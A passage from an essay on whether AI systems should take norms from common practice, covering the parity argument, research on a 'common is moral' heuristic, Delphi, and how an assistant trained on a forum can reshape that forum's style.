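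Designers can reasonably make a presumption in favour of common practice the default for a machine that has data on what people do but not on why they do it. The presumption would justify a cafeteria robot leaving the tray rack where it is until someone complains, but not dismissing the complaint.

### Do individual preferences have any more authority?

A developer who prefers to learn from communities could reply that individual preferences have the same problem. Sam wanted to eat the green paste only because he mistook wasabi for avocado. Other people want little because they have adapted to having little, and some want their neighbours to suffer. According to this *parity argument*, a preference gives others a reason to satisfy it only if it passes some test, just as a practice gives people a reason to follow it only if it passes one. If the argument succeeds, nobody can object that some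 community norms are bad and then treat individual preferences as the safe alternative.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel compares several things that an AI system could follow, including a user's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Revealed preferences are a poor choice on their own, because people sometimes want things that harm themselves or others. Gabriel thinks developers need principles that people with different moral outlooks could accept as fair. He doesn't conclude that they should follow common practice, which people can share for centuries without finding it fair.

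Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences don't capture everything people value, and that developers should align a system with standards appropriate to its role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant. They think the people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A developer who collects a forum's most popular replies hasn't given its members a chance to argue about which norms the system should follow.

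The parity is also incomplete, because a preference belongs to somebody in a way that a regularity doesn't. If Ann wants cake and doesn't get it, she may be disappointed. But suppose 90 in every 100 diners return their trays, nobody minds whether they do, and robots take over the clearing. If the diners then stop returning their trays, no one has lost anything.

People also have a special say over their own lives that doesn't depend on choosing wisely. A competent patient may refuse an operation that would help her. If everyone in her village thinks she should have it, their view may be good advice, but it doesn't entitle the surgeon to operate.

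In their theory of appropriateness, Leibo and colleagues trace people's tastes to their community's approval and disapproval. They might answer that someone who sides with the individual is often siding with an older norm. Ann's taste for cake may have come from such a norm, but she is still the one who goes without cake.

So the parity argument works against anyone who thinks that a preference justifies itself. But it shows only that a preference and a practice each need a further premise to give anyone a reason, and "let people decide their own affairs unless they harm others" is easier to defend than "do what most people here do".

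### From "common" to "right"

Children seem to infer easily from how a group behaves how its members ought to behave. In *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho (2017) introduced children aged 4 to 13 to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, which differed in harmless ways, such as which berries they ate. When the children then met a Hibble who ate the berries that Glerks usually ate, they judged him negatively, though older children did so less.

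Roberts and colleagues found the same result whether the two groups were competing or cooperating. They also tested whether children simply dislike it when someone acts out of character, and found that the group's pattern mattered rather than the individual's past behaviour.

The children might have been making a sensible guess. If every Hibble eats one kind of berry, the other kind may be bad for Hibbles, or the group may have a rule that nobody mentioned. But the experimenters had told the children only what Hibbles do, and the children treated this as enough to criticise someone.

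In *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic in the Stability and Change of Moral Norms* (2018), Björn Lindström and colleagues found something similar in adults. In nine experiments, they varied how common generous and selfish behaviour was among people in a social interaction. Participants judged both kinds of behaviour to be more moral and less deserving of punishment when common than when rare. They also judged common behaviour faster.

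Unlike in the berry example, nobody in these experiments needed to guess at a hidden danger. Going easier on selfishness when everyone is selfish is still partly excusable, because the others in such a group would exploit a generous person. That might justify punishing a selfish person less, but it doesn't explain why generosity should be *less* moral when it is rare and probably takes more effort.

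Lindström and colleagues then simulated populations whose members all judged in this way. Norms in the simulations stayed stable for long periods and sometimes changed suddenly, as real moral norms do.

These results matter for anyone who publishes a description of a norm. If a moderator accurately posted that most members enjoy jokes about newcomers, some readers would probably think better of the jokes, even if the moderator didn't mean to recommend them.

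### Delphi

In October 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model that answers questions about right and wrong. They had trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. The first paper, *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms* (2021), reported that human raters approved of 92.1% of its answers. Jiang and colleagues called their approach descriptive because they had trained Delphi on people's judgements rather than on a moral theory.

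Zeerak Talat and colleagues replied within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argued that when a system passes judgement on whatever situation a user describes, its outputs are normative claims, no matter what its makers call them, and that averaging crowdworkers' opinions doesn't settle ethical questions. They wanted researchers to focus on how people use such technology and who is accountable for it.

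To see who was right, it helps to separate what happens in training from what happens afterwards. Suppose 70% of annotators call an action rude and 30% call it fine. A standard way to train a model penalises it according to the probability *p* that it gives to "rude":

$$\text{average loss} = -\,0.7\log p \;-\; 0.3\log(1-p)$$

The loss is smallest when *p* is 0.7, so training rewards the model for matching the split among people. The labels are now a standard that its answers can meet or fail, which makes them normative only in McPherson's generic sense. Meteorologists also train models to match rainfall data, and doing so doesn't imply that rain is good. At this stage Jiang and colleagues could fairly call Delphi descriptive.

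The next step was to turn the prediction into an answer. "About 70% of American annotators would call this rude" is a claim that someone could check by asking more annotators. Shortening it to "It's rude" omits the 30% who disagree and the fact that the answer is a prediction, and it turns a claim about annotators into a judgment of the user's own behaviour. If she asks why she should care, the only reason the training data provide is that other people thought so.

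Talat and colleagues had the stronger argument on this point. But a careful label wouldn't have fully removed the difficulty, because people tend to treat a judgement as correct when they learn that it is common.

*Investigating Machine Moral Judgement Through the Delphi Experiment*, the version that Jiang and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, presents Delphi more narrowly, as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants. It reports that Delphi has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. It also links the project to John Rawls's proposal to develop moral principles from people's considered judgements, and explores hybrid systems that combine learned judgements with explicit principles. This improves on learning from judgements alone, because Rawls wanted principles and judgements to correct each other. But somebody still has to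 choose the principles, which can't be done by counting annotators' answers.

But the 2025 paper also shows Delphi working as a component of other AI systems. If a second system uses Delphi to check what it is about to do, and drops anything Delphi labels wrong, then the forecast of what American annotators would say has become a rule for that system, even though the forecast's accuracy may not have changed.

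### The translator and the scold

A translator can tell a foreign visitor to the cafeteria that people here return their trays, and that someone will probably scold her if she doesn't, while thinking the custom is silly. He can even say that she "should" return her tray. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a meat-eater who tells his vegetarian friend that she shouldn't eat a dish because it has meat in it. He speaks from her point of view without sharing it, and she understands this.

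A diner who scolds is putting pressure on the visitor, who can reasonably ask her what is wrong with leaving a tray. "Most people return them" would be an odd answer to that question, though it was all that anyone needed from the translator.

The visitor who returns her tray to be polite falls between these two. Valentini says that someone who takes off her shoes in a Hindu temple only out of respect for the worshippers complies with the norm without being one of its supporters. A machine could presumably comply in a similar way if its developer had a reason to want it to. Enforcing the norm on other people requires a stronger reason, because they haven't chosen to follow it.

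The difference is clearest with an exclusionary norm. From 1936 until the 1960s, the *Green Book* listed hotels, restaurants and garages that would serve Black travellers in the United States. It gave readers accurate information about an unjust practice so that they could avoid humiliation and danger. A hotel clerk who turned Black guests away knew roughly the same facts about local custom but used them to keep the practice going. Testing how well the clerk and a reader of the *Green Book* could predict which hotels would refuse a guest would not distinguish between them.

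The same goes for models trained on a community's behaviour. A researcher who uses Gerard and Volkova's density score only to study a forum is in the translator's position, while a model trained on the score's labels is something like a participant. Moderators who use the score to hide unusual replies are also using it to do the scold's job.

There can still be good reasons to build such a model. A support group may have excellent reasons to want replies that match its customs. Newcomers may find them reassuring, for example. Those reasons concern what is good for the group, and the developer has to find out whether they apply. Gerard and Volkova advise against using the method this way without consent and governance, which fits this distinction between what a group usually does and what is good for it.

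### When the prediction changes the practice

A participant can also change the custom it learned. Suppose 60% of a forum's replies are blunt and 40% are gentle. A developer trains an assistant to write in the more common style, and it then writes a tenth of each month's replies. Suppose also that human members copy the mixture they saw the month before. If *s* is the share of blunt replies in one month and *a* is the share that the assistant writes, then

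$$s_{\text{next}} = (1-a)\,s + a$$

In the first month with the assistant, 64% of replies are blunt. By the tenth month, 86% of all replies and about 85% of those people write themselves are blunt, though nobody decided that bluntness was better. If members didn't copy what they saw, the overall share would stay at 64%.

The developer might not notice anything wrong. When she started, predicting a blunt reply from a member was right 60% of the time, and ten months later it is right 85% of the time. Her description became more accurate because the forum moved towards it. If 40% of replies had been blunt at the start, the same procedure would have produced a gentle assistant and an increasingly gentle forum, and her figures would have looked just as good.

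Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) study situations like this in *Performative Prediction*. Write *D(θ)* for the data that result when people use a model with settings *θ*, and *ℓ* for the size of its error on one case *z*. They call a model *performatively stable* if it satisfies

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta^{*})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

At a stable point, no other settings would predict better on the data that the model's own use has produced. A developer who reaches one has no reason to retrain, but that doesn't make the outcome good. In the example, a forum where everyone is blunt and the model always predicts bluntness is stable, and so is one where everyone is gentle and it always predicts gentleness.

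A prediction can also make itself false. If a navigation app tells every driver that a side road is empty, the road fills up. Similarly, forum members who are proud of being unpredictable might drop a phrase as soon as the assistant starts using it. Which effect is stronger depends on members' reasons for writing as they do, which the original record of replies doesn't include.

Enforcement could keep a practice going after the norm behind it has lapsed. Suppose a forum's members once scolded anyone who left out a greeting, and the moderators trained a program to hide posts without one. Ten years later, the members may no longer care about greetings, but everyone will still include them because the program hides posts that don't. On Woods's account, the norm would no longer be in force, since the members no longer take breaches seriously. An observer who looked only at the posts would find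 perfect compliance, and might use them to train the next program.

A developer could estimate how much of a pattern comes from her own system by withholding the assistant from some randomly chosen forums and comparing them with the rest after a year. If bluntness has stayed at 60% in the forums without the assistant and risen to 86% in the others, the assistant has probably caused the rise. The comparison would be less reliable if many people belonged to both kinds of forum, because they could bring the new style into the forums without the assistant.
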